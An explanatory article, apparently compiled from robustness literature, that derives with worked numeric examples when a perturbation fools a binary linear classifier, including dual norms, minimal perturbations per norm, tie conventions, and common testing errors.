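# When a perturbation fools a binary linear classifier: the margin-distance criterion and the directions it marks as dangerous

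## Linear classifiers, margins and the size of a perturbation

A binary linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and picks the class by the sign of the total. For a correctly classified point, the margin is how far its total is from zero. A perturbation, or change to the input, makes the classifier get that point wrong exactly when it pushes the total towards the wrong sign by more than the margin. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove this in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, as a short lemma used for a result about groups of classifiers.

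Linear classifiers are simple, fast and work well on inputs with very many features. A text filter, for instance, can use the count of each vocabulary word as a feature. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) describes an Android malware detector that labels an app as malware when its total score is zero or higher. Because the detector is linear, it needs little computation on large data sets. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a class, also becomes a linear classifier when that probability is turned into a yes or no. Ng (2019) notes in *CS229 Lecture Notes* that the estimated probability is at least one half exactly when the weighted sum is at least zero.

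The last layer of a neural network that decides between two classes is usually a linear classifier too, but its inputs are features that the earlier layers compute, not the raw image or text. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) considers a special case in which a matrix W maps the input to a shorter list of features, and a linear classifier with weights u acts on those features. Together, the two steps are a linear classifier on the raw input with weight vector Wᵀu, so everything below holds for the raw input as well. In an ordinary network the earlier layers are not linear, and no single weight vector on the raw input reproduces the network's output for all inputs.

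### Score, label and margin

Write the input as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), one for each feature. The classifier consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per feature, and a single number b, the bias. Its score is

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

The predicted label is +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative.

A three-feature example is enough to check every later claim by hand. Let w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −1, and take the point x = (2, 1, 1), whose true label is +1. The score is 2·2 − 1·1 + 2·1 − 1 = 4, so the classifier correctly predicts +1. Each weight is the amount the score changes when its feature increases by one unit, so raising the first feature by one unit adds 2 to the score and raising the second subtracts 1. The bias is the score of an input whose features are all zero, so this classifier would label that input −1.

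When the score is exactly zero, Ng assigns the label +1, while Dbouk and Shanbhag assign −1. The choice matters little as long as a point counts as misclassified only when its score has strictly the wrong sign, as it does in Dbouk and Shanbhag's lemma.

The points with score zero form the decision boundary. In the example, these are the points with 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ = 1, which form a plane in three-dimensional space. With more features, the boundary is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a plane. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) both lie on the boundary. Their difference, (1, 2, 0), is a step along the boundary, and its dot product with w is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The dot product is zero for any two boundary points because their scores are equal and the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

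The margin of a labelled point is its score times its true label, y f(x), where y is +1 or −1. For both classes, the margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The example point has a score of 4 and a true label of +1, so its margin is 4. If its true label were −1, the same score would give a margin of −4.

### The dot product, and why margin is not distance

A perturbation is a vector δ that someone adds to the input, so that the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. Since the weights and the bias stay as they are, the score changes by w·δ, and the whole subject comes down to how large that dot product can get and with which sign. Besides the sum of products, the dot product has a geometric form:

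w·δ = (length of w) × (length of δ) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors and "length" is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares. For the example, w has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

The cosine is 1 when δ points the same way as w, 0 when the two are at a right angle, and −1 when δ points the opposite way. A step of length 1 can therefore change the score by any amount from −3 to 3. The step (0, 0, −1), which lowers the third feature by one, has length 1 and changes the score by −2. Its cosine is −2/3, so it makes an angle of about 132 degrees with w. Part of the step points against w, and the rest is perpendicular to w and doesn't affect the score.

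The margin alone does not measure how safe a point is, because it depends on the scale of w and b. Multiplying both by 10 gives weights (20, −10, 20) and bias −10, and raises the example point's score and margin from 4 to 40. Every score keeps its sign, so no prediction changes and the decision boundary stays where it was. Ng makes the same observation with a factor of 2 and concludes that the raw margin is a poor measure of confidence, since rescaling can make it arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

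The distance avoids this problem. It is the length of the shortest perturbation that takes the point to the decision boundary, and it equals the margin divided by the length of the weight vector w. In the example, a unit step directly against w lowers the score by 3, so reducing a margin of 4 to zero takes a step of length 4/3. After the multiplication by 10, the margin is 40 and the length of w is 30, so the distance is still 4/3. Unlike the margin, which is in units of score, the distance is in units of the input and can be compared across classifiers.

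Even then, the comparison assumes that the classifiers take the input in the same units. Suppose someone records the first feature on a scale ten times finer, so that 2 becomes 20, and divides its weight by 10 to compensate. The score is still 4, but the weight vector is now (0.2, −1, 2), with length about 2.24, so the distance rises from 1.33 to about 1.78. When the features are of different kinds, such as a word count and a file size, the distance therefore depends on a choice about how much change in one counts as equal to a given change in the other.

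The literature uses these names inconsistently. Ng calls the margin defined above the "functional margin" and the distance the "geometric margin". Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, call the distance the "decision margin". Dbouk and Shanbhag write the distance as ζ, which is worth keeping because it cannot be mistaken for a margin.

### How large is a perturbation?

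So far "length" has meant straight-line length, but there are other ways to measure a perturbation. A norm is a rule that assigns a size to a vector, and most work on linear classifiers uses one of three. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. Two perturbations with the same size in one norm can have very different sizes in another. In an image with 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 and changing a single pixel by 1 both give a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1. The first has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ1 size of 100, while the second has size 1 in both norms.

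The choice of norm matters because an attacker usually works under a limit. The budget, written ε, is the largest size that a perturbation may have in the chosen norm. With an ℓ2 budget the attacker may make a small overall change, spread over the features in any proportion. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every feature at once, each by up to ε; Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, adopt this version for images, where it means that no pixel moves by more than ε. With an ℓ1 budget the attacker can afford a large change to a few features but only a tiny change to all of them. (Nothing in the ℓ1 norm forbids spreading the change thinly. Against a linear classifier there is just nothing to gain by it.)

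None of these norms is right for every problem. Mądry and colleagues treat the set of allowed perturbations as a choice that depends on the problem, and they mention small rotations and shifts of an image as changes that norms capture poorly. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person, but many of its pixels may have changed a lot, which makes the perturbation large in all three norms. Saying that a point is "safe up to ε" therefore covers only one kind of change, and the point may still be vulnerable to others.

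The dual norm of w relates a budget on the input to its effect on the score. It is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can produce. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) formally defines the dual norm of a vector as the largest absolute value of its dot product with any vector of size at most 1. Each norm on perturbations has its own dual norm on weights.

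| Norm that limits the perturbation | Size of the perturbation | Dual norm, applied to w | Value for w = (2, −1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | ℓ2 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | ℓ1 | 5 |
| ℓ1 | sum of all changes, ignoring signs | ℓ∞ | 2 |

The ℓ2 row follows from the cosine formula, since the cosine is at most 1 and a step of length 1 can therefore raise the score by at most the length of w. In the ℓ∞ row, each of the three features can move by up to one unit. Moving each one in the direction that raises the score gains 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the ℓ1 row, the moves can total only one unit, so the largest gain is 2, from putting the whole unit on a feature whose weight has the largest absolute value. Any share given to the second feature raises the score only half as much. Reversing the signs of the perturbation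 lowers the score by the same amount, so the dual norm measures the largest change in either direction. A budget of ε instead of 1 multiplies that change by ε.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that many small changes add up under an ℓ∞ budget. This effect is easy to miss with three features. Suppose instead that a classifier has 10,000 weights, each of size 0.1, and an attacker may change each feature by 0.01. No single change moves the score by more than 0.001, but together they can move it by 10. This maximum is the budget times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is 1,000 here and tends to grow with the number of features.

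For any of the three norms, the distance from a correctly classified point to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the matching dual norm of w. The distance of 4/3 above is the ℓ2 case.

### What "adversarial" adds

A perturbation can come from sensor noise, a typing error or image compression, but it is adversarial only if someone chose it to cause a mistake. Mądry and colleagues, who describe adversarial examples in this way, report that random noise causes such errors only a small fraction of the time, while a perturbation in a calculated direction often causes them. The cosine in the dot product suggests a possible reason. A step of a given length has its full effect only if it points straight toward the decision boundary, and random noise is not aimed in that direction.

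Petersen and Zech give a stricter definition. The altered input must lie within a set distance of the original and still belong to the same true class, as a human would judge it. The classifier must label the original correctly and the altered input incorrectly. In their example, a photograph of a panda with faint noise added still looks like a panda to a person, but the network outputs "wombat".

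In the simpler sense used in Dbouk and Shanbhag's lemma, a perturbation fools a classifier if it turns a correctly classified point into a misclassified one while the true label y is held fixed. This definition sets no limit on the perturbation's size and does not require that y still fit the altered point. The perturbation (−100, 0, 0) fools the example classifier because it lowers the score from 4 to −196, but it is not small in any of the three norms, and the weights don't determine whether the altered point should still be labeled +1.

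## Testing whether a given perturbation fools the classifier

Take a correctly classified point x with true label y, so that its margin y f(x) is positive. A perturbation δ fools the classifier at x if and only if

−y w·δ > y f(x).

The right-hand side is the margin. The left-hand side, called the push from here on, is how far δ moves the score towards the wrong sign. If the true label is +1, the push is the drop in the score, and if the true label is −1, it is the rise. If the push is negative, δ increases the margin. The test requires computing only one score and one dot product.

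### The proof, and a second form of the criterion

The proof only uses the fact that the score is a weighted sum plus a constant. Adding δ to the input gives

f(x + δ) = w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ = f(x) + w·δ.

Multiplying by the true label turns scores into margins:

y f(x + δ) = y f(x) + y w·δ.

The classifier gets x + δ wrong exactly when y f(x + δ) = y f(x) + y w·δ is negative. Rearranging gives −y w·δ > y f(x), which is therefore necessary and sufficient for misclassification.

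For any labelled point x, the inequality holds exactly when the classifier gets x + δ wrong, whether or not the original margin is positive. The assumption that x starts out correctly classified is needed only to call the result "fooling", since δ has not fooled a classifier that was already wrong about x.

Dbouk and Shanbhag state the criterion as two conditions that must hold together. Writing ‖w‖* for the dual norm of w and ζ for the distance, they are

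−y w·δ > 0 and |w·δ| / ‖w‖* > ζ.

The sign condition (left) requires δ to have a positive projection on −y w, the direction that reduces the margin. The distance condition (right) requires the change in score to be large enough, whatever its sign.

The two forms are equivalent. If the short form holds, the push exceeds a positive margin, so the push is positive, which is the sign condition. Since y is +1 or −1, the push and w·δ have the same absolute value, so a positive push equals |w·δ|. The short form therefore becomes |w·δ| > y f(x), and dividing both sides by ‖w‖* gives the distance condition, because ζ is the margin divided by ‖w‖*. Conversely, if both conditions hold, the sign condition makes the push equal to |w·δ|, and multiplying the distance condition by ‖w‖* gives the short form.

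The two forms differ only when every weight is zero. The score is then b for all inputs, and no perturbation can change it. The short form still gives the right answer, since a push of zero never exceeds a positive margin, but the two-part form divides by zero. The short form is also easier to calculate, while the two-part form is more useful for diagnosis because it shows whether a perturbation failed by going the wrong way or by not going far enough.

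### Four perturbations of the example point

The example point x = (2, 1, 1) has true label +1 and a score of 4, so a perturbation fools the classifier if it lowers the score by more than 4. The point's distance to the decision boundary is 1.33 in the ℓ2 norm, 0.8 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1.

| Perturbation δ | Push | New score | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | ℓ1 size | Fools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1, −1) | 5 | −1 | 1.73 | 1 | 3 | yes |
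| (3, 4, −1) | 0 | 4 | 5.10 | 4 | 8 | no |
| (1, −1, 1) | −5 | 9 | 1.73 | 1 | 3 | no |
| (−1.5, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.5 | 2.5 | no |

The perturbation (−1, 1, −1) changes the three features in ways that lower the score by 2, 1 and 2. The total reduction of 5 exceeds the original score of 4, so the score falls to −1 and the predicted class changes. Reversing the signs gives (1, −1, 1), which is equally large and so still satisfies the distance condition, but it fails the sign condition because it raises the score to 9.

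The largest of the four perturbations by far, (3, 4, −1), leaves the score unchanged. Raising the first feature by 3 adds 6 to the score, raising the second by 4 subtracts 4, and lowering the third by 1 subtracts 2. The point moves 5.1 units parallel to the decision boundary and gets no closer to it.

The perturbation (−1.5, −1, 0) does not fool the classifier, even though its push is positive and its length of 1.80 exceeds the ℓ2 distance of 1.33. The second feature has a negative weight, so lowering it raises the score and cancels a third of the reduction from changing the first feature. In ℓ2, |w·δ| / ‖w‖* is the length of the part of δ that lies along w. This is only 2/3, or 0.67, for (−1.5, −1, 0), compared with 5/3, or 1.67, for (−1, 1, −1), which has a total length of 1.73.

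### What the norm does and does not affect

Whether a perturbation fools the classifier does not depend on which norm the distance condition uses. The condition divides both the change in score and the margin by the same dual norm, so the norm cancels. For the perturbation (−1, 1, −1), the condition compares 5/3 with 4/3 in ℓ2, 5/5 with 4/5 in ℓ∞, and 5/2 with 4/2 in ℓ1, and the ratio is 1.25 in every case.

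When an attacker has a budget, the norm determines which perturbations are allowed. The perturbation (−1, 1, −1) has size 1 in ℓ∞, 1.73 in ℓ2 and 3 in ℓ1, so of these three norms, a budget of 1 allows it only in ℓ∞. The classifier gets the altered point wrong whichever norm is used.

Size and score are connected by Hölder's inequality, which for any norm and its dual states that

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖* × (size of δ).

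This is the definition of the dual norm, scaled from perturbations of size 1 to perturbations of any size. Now suppose δ fools the classifier. The distance condition gives |w·δ| > ζ‖w‖*, and combining the two inequalities gives

‖w‖* × (size of δ) ≥ |w·δ| > ζ‖w‖*.

Dividing by ‖w‖* gives "size of δ" > ζ, so every perturbation that fools the classifier is larger than ζ, the distance to the boundary. Dbouk and Shanbhag use this step to show that if some perturbation within a budget ε fools a classifier, then ζ is below ε.

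The converse is false. All four perturbations in the table are larger than the distance in all three norms, and three of them fail. A size above ζ is necessary but not sufficient. (It is sufficient for a perturbation aimed as well as possible, but that is a fact about the best perturbation of a given size, not about the one being tested.)

Because the argument works for every norm, a perturbation cannot fool the classifier if its size in even one norm is less than the corresponding distance to the boundary. For example, (−0.79, 0.79, −0.79) has an ℓ2 size of 1.37 and an ℓ1 size of 2.37, both above the corresponding distances, so neither norm rules it out. But its ℓ∞ size is 0.79, just under the ℓ∞ distance of 0.8, so it cannot fool the classifier, and it leaves a score of 0.05. When δ is known, the dot product gives the answer directly. A bound on size is useful when δ is unknown, for example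 when an engineer knows only that a sensor's error never exceeds 0.79 in any feature.

### When the score lands exactly on zero

Doubling (−1.5, −1, 0) gives δ = (−3, −2, 0), with a push of exactly 4. The altered point is (−1, −1, 1) and its score is 0, so whether δ fools the classifier depends on which class a score of 0 is assigned to by convention.

Under Dbouk and Shanbhag's lemma, a perturbation that moves a point with true label +1 exactly onto the decision boundary does not fool the classifier, even though their own decision rule gives the perturbed point the wrong label, −1. The lemma uses > for both classes. Matching their decision rule exactly would take ≥ for points whose true label is +1, while matching Ng's rule would take ≥ for points whose true label is −1.

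Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, also treat the classes alike but make the opposite assumption about ties, that a score of zero flips the label. This suits their work because they measure the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the label, and under their convention that perturbation exists and has size exactly ζ. Under the strict convention, which requires the score to pass zero, there is no smallest one, because any perturbation that flips the label can be shrunk slightly and still flip it. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, restate the criterion for classifiers without a bias and use both conventions within one paragraph.

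The convention also determines whether a budget of exactly ζ is enough to fool the classifier, in addition to whether a smallest fooling perturbation exists. If a score of zero counts as a flip, that budget is enough, and a fooling perturbation must have size at least ζ. Under the strict convention it is not enough, and the size must be above ζ. The convention does not change the value of ζ or the result for any perturbation that leaves a nonzero score.

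Ties, meaning scores of exactly zero, are very unlikely with continuous measurements but common with word counts and whole-number weights, as in the example.

Rounding in computer arithmetic can also make a score that should be zero slightly positive or negative. The *FAQ* for Foolbox, a software library for attacking classifiers, warns that in rare cases a seemingly deterministic model can give varying results near the decision boundary, for example because a sum is computed in a non-deterministic way.

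Attack software usually avoids the problem by going slightly past the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents an algorithm that searches for small perturbations that fool neural networks. The search can often converge to a point on the boundary, so the algorithm multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. Foolbox's versions use the same 2% overshoot by default. Applied to (−3, −2, 0), the overshoot gives (−3.06, −2.04, 0), a push of 4.08 and a score of −0.08, which is misclassified under every convention.

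The extra 2% can push a perturbation over the budget, though. If the ℓ∞ budget is 3, (−3, −2, 0) is within it but (−3.06, −2.04, 0) is not. Dbouk and Shanbhag also include a constant equal to 5% of the budget in their attack, but they then rescale the perturbation so that its size equals the budget.

### Errors in applying the test

The simplest safeguard is to run the actual classifier on both x and x + δ. The difference between the two scores should equal w·δ up to rounding, and the sign of the new score should match the verdict. Someone who skips this check will miss all of the following errors, and someone who does only half of it will still miss a few.

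The bias is easy to leave out because software often stores it separately from the weights. The reference page for logistic regression in the Python library scikit-learn, *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, lists the two as separate attributes. Without the bias, the example point scores 5 instead of 4. The push of (−1, 1, −1) is also 5, so the strict test reports that it does not fool the classifier, when the real score after the change is −1. Comparing the difference in scores with w·δ will not reveal the mistake, because the bias cancels. The mistake is visible when the hand-computed scores are compared with the classifier's own, since they all differ by the same amount, here 1.

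Checking only whether |w·δ| exceeds the margin ignores the sign of w·δ. By this test, (1, −1, 1) fools the classifier, even though that perturbation raises the score from 4 to 9. A test with this error always gives δ and −δ the same result. At a correctly classified point, at most one of them can fool a linear classifier, because they move the score in opposite directions.

A related mistake is to store the labels as 0 and 1 when the criterion needs +1 and −1. If y is 0 for the negative class, both sides of the inequality are zero for every point in that class, so the test never reports one as fooled, however large the perturbation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends raising the budget and verifying that the attack's success rate keeps increasing and eventually reaches 100%. This check catches the mistake because a large enough budget can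 fool a linear classifier at every correctly classified point, provided the features can take any value and w is not zero. If the success rate stalls at the share of points in one class, the labels may be the cause.

Mixing norms can make a harmful perturbation look safe or a safe one look harmful. The perturbation (−1, 1, −1) has an ℓ∞ size of 1, which looks too small to matter when compared with the ℓ2 distance of 1.33. The right comparison is with the ℓ∞ distance of 0.8, which it exceeds. The perturbation (−1.5, 0, 0) has a push of 3, and dividing that by the ℓ2 length of w gives 1. This exceeds the ℓ∞ distance of 0.8 and suggests that the classifier is fooled, but the new score is 1, so the classification is still correct. A disagreement between the short form and the two-part form indicates this error, because the short form contains no norm.

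With many features the mismatch can be very large. The earlier classifier with 10,000 weights of size 0.1 has an ℓ1 norm of 1,000 and an ℓ2 norm of 10, so a point with a margin of 5 is 0.5 from the boundary in ℓ2 but 0.005 in ℓ∞. A checker who compared an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 with the ℓ2 distance of 0.5 would call the point safe by a factor of 50, even though the budget is twice what an attacker needs.

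Treating the score itself as a distance is a cruder version of the same mistake. An older scikit-learn reference page encouraged it by describing the score as the signed distance to the hyperplane. The later page correctly describes the score as "proportional to" that distance. The two are equal only when w has length 1. A reader who trusted the older wording would think the example point was 4 units from the boundary and dismiss the perturbation (−1, 1, −1), whose length is 1.73, as too short to reach it.

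Errors with units are harder to spot, because each number looks reasonable on its own. Many classifiers are trained on standardised features. scikit-learn's *StandardScaler*, for example, subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the example classifier works on standardised features, and in raw units the first feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 10, while the other two have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A raw change of (−1, 1, −1) then reaches the classifier as (−0.1, 1, −1). Its push is 3.2 instead of 5, so the score stays positive at 0.8.

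Standardising δ itself doesn't fix this, because it subtracts the mean from a quantity that is already a difference. The result is (−0.6, 1, −1), which gives a push of 4.2 and the wrong verdict again. The safe way is to standardise x and x + δ separately and then subtract, so that the mean cancels. Alternatively, one can divide each weight by its feature's standard deviation, which here gives (0.2, −1, 2), and take the dot product with the raw δ.

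Images raise the same issue. In an example from Foolbox, a network receives pixel values between 0 and 1, and the preprocessing divides one colour channel by 0.229, so a change of 0.01 in that channel's pixels becomes a change of about 0.044. Foolbox takes the means and standard deviations as a separate setting so that the image's permitted range stays in pixel units. The Foolbox FAQ lists this kind of mismatch as a likely cause when a perturbation returned by the library does not fool the user's own model, and it suggests comparing the two sets of outputs.

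A perturbation built up in steps can exceed its budget even when each step is within it, so the size to check is that of the total change, the final input minus the original. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent* (2025) reports a case in published code where each step stayed within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but the steps compounded beyond it. The original authors confirmed the mistake. In the running example, two steps of (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) each respect an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, but together they make (−1, 1, −1), which has size 1 and fools the classifier. By Hölder's inequality, no perturbation of size 0.5 can cross a distance of 0.8, so a reported success at that budget means the calculation contains an error.

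The last error is to apply the test to a point that the classifier already gets wrong. If the example point has true label −1, its margin is −4. The short form still correctly shows whether the altered point is misclassified, and because it holds even for δ = 0, it also shows that the point was misclassified before any perturbation. The two-part form does not show this if ζ is computed from the absolute value of the score. It then accepts (1, −1, 1), which raises the score from 4 to 9, as though the perturbation had caused the mistake. It correctly rejects (−1, 1, −1), which lowers the score to −1 and corrects the classification.

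Published measurements treat misclassified points differently. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of attacks and defences on image classifiers, defines an attack's success rate relative to the number of correctly classified points. Foolbox returns a misclassified input unchanged, without running the attack, and records a distance of 0. Fawzi and colleagues measure how far a point must move to flip its predicted label, whether or not that label was right. The example point with true label −1 would therefore contribute 0 to an average distance computed from Foolbox's output and 1.33 to one that uses Fawzi and colleagues' definition.

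## Finding the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier

By Hölder's inequality, no perturbation smaller than the distance ζ can fool the classifier. For every norm, there is a perturbation of size ζ that takes the point to the decision boundary, and any longer step in the same direction fools the classifier. An attacker who knows w and b can therefore calculate the best perturbation without a search. The calculation changes when the attacker can alter only some of the features, or can alter them only within limits.

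### The formula for the distance and the direction

By the definition of the dual norm, at least one vector g of size 1 has w·g = ‖w‖*. Take

δ = −y ζ g.

The perturbation δ = −yζg has size ζ. Since y² = 1, it reduces the margin by −y w·δ = ζ w·g = ζ‖w‖*. This equals the original margin, so the altered point has a score of zero.

This argument holds for any norm. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) gives an explicit formula for the nearest point on a plane in any norm. He used it for the harder problem of choosing the plane that minimizes the total distance to the misclassified points. Computing the distance from one point to a given plane takes one line of arithmetic, but for every ℓp norm except ℓ1, he shows that a decision problem related to choosing the plane is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it.

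The ℓp family includes all three norms used so far. For a number p of at least 1, the ℓp norm raises the absolute value of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. The ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag quote a result that Melachrinoudis published in 1997, which gives the distance and the best direction for the whole family:

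ζ = y f(x) / ‖w‖_q and gᵢ = sign(wᵢ) |wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1).

Because (q − 1)p = q, raising the absolute values of g's numerators to the power p and adding them gives the sum of |wᵢ|^q. The p-th root of that sum is ‖w‖_q^(q−1), which equals the denominator, so g has size 1. The dot product w·g is the sum of |wᵢ|^q divided by ‖w‖_q^(q−1), which equals ‖w‖_q, the largest value possible.

### The example point in each norm

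In ℓ2, q is 2 and the exponent q − 1 is 1, so the best direction is w itself, reversed because the true label is +1. At the example point x = (2, 1, 1), where the ℓ2 distance is 4/3, the smallest perturbation is

δ = −(4/9)(2, −1, 2), or about (−0.89, 0.44, −0.89).

This is the perpendicular from the point to the boundary.

For the ℓ∞ norm, q = 1 and the exponent is 0, so each nonzero weight contributes only its sign. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.8, which gives δ = (−0.8, 0.8, −0.8).

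In ℓ1, q is infinite and the formula for g does not apply. Code that computes q as p/(p − 1), as Dbouk and Shanbhag's pseudocode does, divides by zero here. A smallest perturbation can instead be found by putting the whole change on a feature whose weight has the largest absolute value. Lowering the first feature by 2 gives δ = (−2, 0, 0) and a distance of 2. The third feature has the same weight, so (0, 0, −2) works equally well, as does any split of that decrease between the two features.

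| Perturbation | Smallest in | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.89, 0.44, −0.89) | ℓ2 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 2.22 |
| (−0.8, 0.8, −0.8) | ℓ∞ | 1.39 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| (−2, 0, 0) | ℓ1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0, −1) | ℓ1 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |

All four perturbations take the score to zero, apart from rounding in the first row. Each is the smallest only in the norm listed beside it. Chan (2020), in *Machine Learning I Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, derives the ℓ∞ solution from Hölder's inequality but then says its direction is not optimal because the ℓ2 direction is faster. The ℓ2 direction is faster only when distance is measured in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.85 can reach the boundary with the second perturbation in the table but not with the first.

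Several solutions can also exist in ℓ∞. If a feature has zero weight, the attacker can change that feature by up to ζ without affecting the perturbation's size or its effect on the classifier's score. For 1 < p < ∞, the solution is unique.

### Why the best direction depends on the norm

Under the ℓ1 norm, the smallest perturbation puts the whole change on a feature with the largest weight, as in the calculation of the dual norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single feature, so the smallest perturbation moves a feature with a weight of 0.001 as far as one with a weight of 2.

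The ℓ2 norm squares each change before adding them, so one large change gives a longer perturbation than the same total spread over several features. The perturbation (−2, 0, 0) has length 2. Moving half of that change to the third feature gives (−1, 0, −1), which changes the classifier's score by the same amount but has a length of only 1.41. The second feature has half the weight of the others, but changing it slightly still helps, because a small change adds almost nothing to the length and lets the other two changes shrink. At the optimum, the second feature moves half as far as each of the others, and the length is 1.33.

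Other values of p give results in between. For p = 3, the exponent q − 1 is 0.5, and the three features move in the proportions 1.41 : 1 : 1.41. For p = 1.5, the exponent is 2 and the proportions are 4 : 1 : 4. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the second feature's share approaches zero.

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) altered an image of a handwritten 9 until linear classifiers labelled it an 8. The attack with an ℓ2 budget slightly blurred the whole image, while the attack with an ℓ1 budget changed a few pixels strongly, like specks of salt and pepper.

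Changes to different features may also carry different penalties. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, consider a spammer who loses little by dropping most words from a message but much more by dropping the product's name. They multiply the absolute change in each feature by a penalty and add up the results. The attack with the smallest total then changes only the feature with the highest ratio of absolute weight to penalty. Suppose the penalties per unit of change are 3, 0.25 and 2 for the first, second and third features of the example. The ratios are 0.67, 4 and 1, so the best choice is the second feature, even though its weight is the smallest. Raising it by 4 takes the score to zero with a total penalty of 1, whereas the penalty would be 4 using the third feature and 6 using the first.

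### When some features cannot change

Suppose the attacker cannot change the first feature. The same formulas then apply with that feature's weight set to zero. The reduced weight vector is (0, −1, 2), with ℓ2 length 2.24. The ℓ2 distance rises from 1.33 to 1.79, and the smallest ℓ2 perturbation becomes −(4/5)(0, −1, 2) = (0, 0.8, −1.6). The ℓ∞ distance rises from 0.8 to 1.33. The ℓ1 distance stays at 2 because the third feature has as large a weight as the first, but (0, 0, −2) is now the only solution.

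A restriction can also link features. Suppose the three features are amounts with a fixed total, so the changes must add up to zero. In ℓ2, the attacker replaces w with its projection onto the allowed directions, which is the part of w that lies along them. The rest of w is perpendicular to every allowed perturbation, so it has no effect on how the score changes. Here, the projection subtracts the average weight, 1, from each weight, giving (1, −2, 1). This vector has length 2.45, so the distance is 1.63 and the best perturbation is (−0.67, 1.33, −0.67).

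This shortcut does not carry over to the other norms. The ℓ1 norm of (1, −2, 1) is 4, which would give an ℓ∞ distance of 1. But the perturbation of that size changes the features by (−1, 1, −1), and those changes do not add up to zero. When the changes do add up to zero, the push is three times the rise in the second feature, so that feature must rise by 4/3 and the true ℓ∞ distance is about 1.33.

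If the projection of w is zero, no allowed perturbation changes the score at all, whatever its size.

### When values have limits

A pixel cannot be brighter than white, and a word count cannot fall below zero. Suppose that each feature in the example must stay between 0.5 and 2. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first and third features and raises the second. From the point (2, 1, 1), these features have room to move by 1.5, 0.5 and 1 respectively. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each feature moves by ε or by its available room, whichever is smaller, so the largest possible push is

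2 min(ε, 1.5) + min(ε, 1) + 2 min(ε, 0.5).

At ε = 0.8 the push is 1.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.4, which leaves a score of 0.6 because the third feature can change by only 0.5. The other two features have to make up the difference. The push reaches 4 at ε = 1, where the second feature also meets its upper limit. The threshold is therefore 1, compared with 0.8 without limits, and δ = (−1, 1, −0.5).

In ℓ2, cutting the old solution back to the permitted range again loses some of the push, so the attacker has to take a longer step against w before cutting it back. A step of −0.6w is (−1.2, 0.6, −1.2), which the limits reduce to (−1.2, 0.6, −0.5). The reduced step has a push of exactly 4 and a length of 1.43.

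Chan's two-class version of DeepFool converges to the same answer by repeatedly moving the point to the boundary and clipping it to the permitted range. On this example the score falls from 4 to 0.78, then 0.35, then 0.15, and approaches zero without reaching it, so the attacker still needs a small overshoot.

In ℓ1, the attacker changes the feature with the largest weight as far as its limit allows, then moves on to the next. Lowering the first feature by 1.5 and the third by 0.5 gives a push of 4, and the distance is still 2. Such limits also explain why an ℓ1 attack on an image alters several pixels. Demontis and colleagues used an ℓ1 budget of 2,000 for their digits. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, no pixel can change by more than 255, so an attacker must change at least eight pixels to use the whole budget.

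Limits on feature values can make an attack impossible. If the values in the example must stay between 1 and 2, the third feature cannot fall, and the largest possible push is 2 + 1 = 3. No budget is then large enough to fool the classifier at this point. If the success rate stops short of 100% as the budget grows, a tester should check the permitted range before looking for a mistake in the code.

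### Yes/no features

Many text filters and malware detectors record only whether each feature is present (1) or absent (0). Changing a feature from 0 to 1 adds its weight to the score, and changing it from 1 to 0 subtracts it. Each flip therefore changes the margin by a fixed amount, and the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is the one with the fewest flips.

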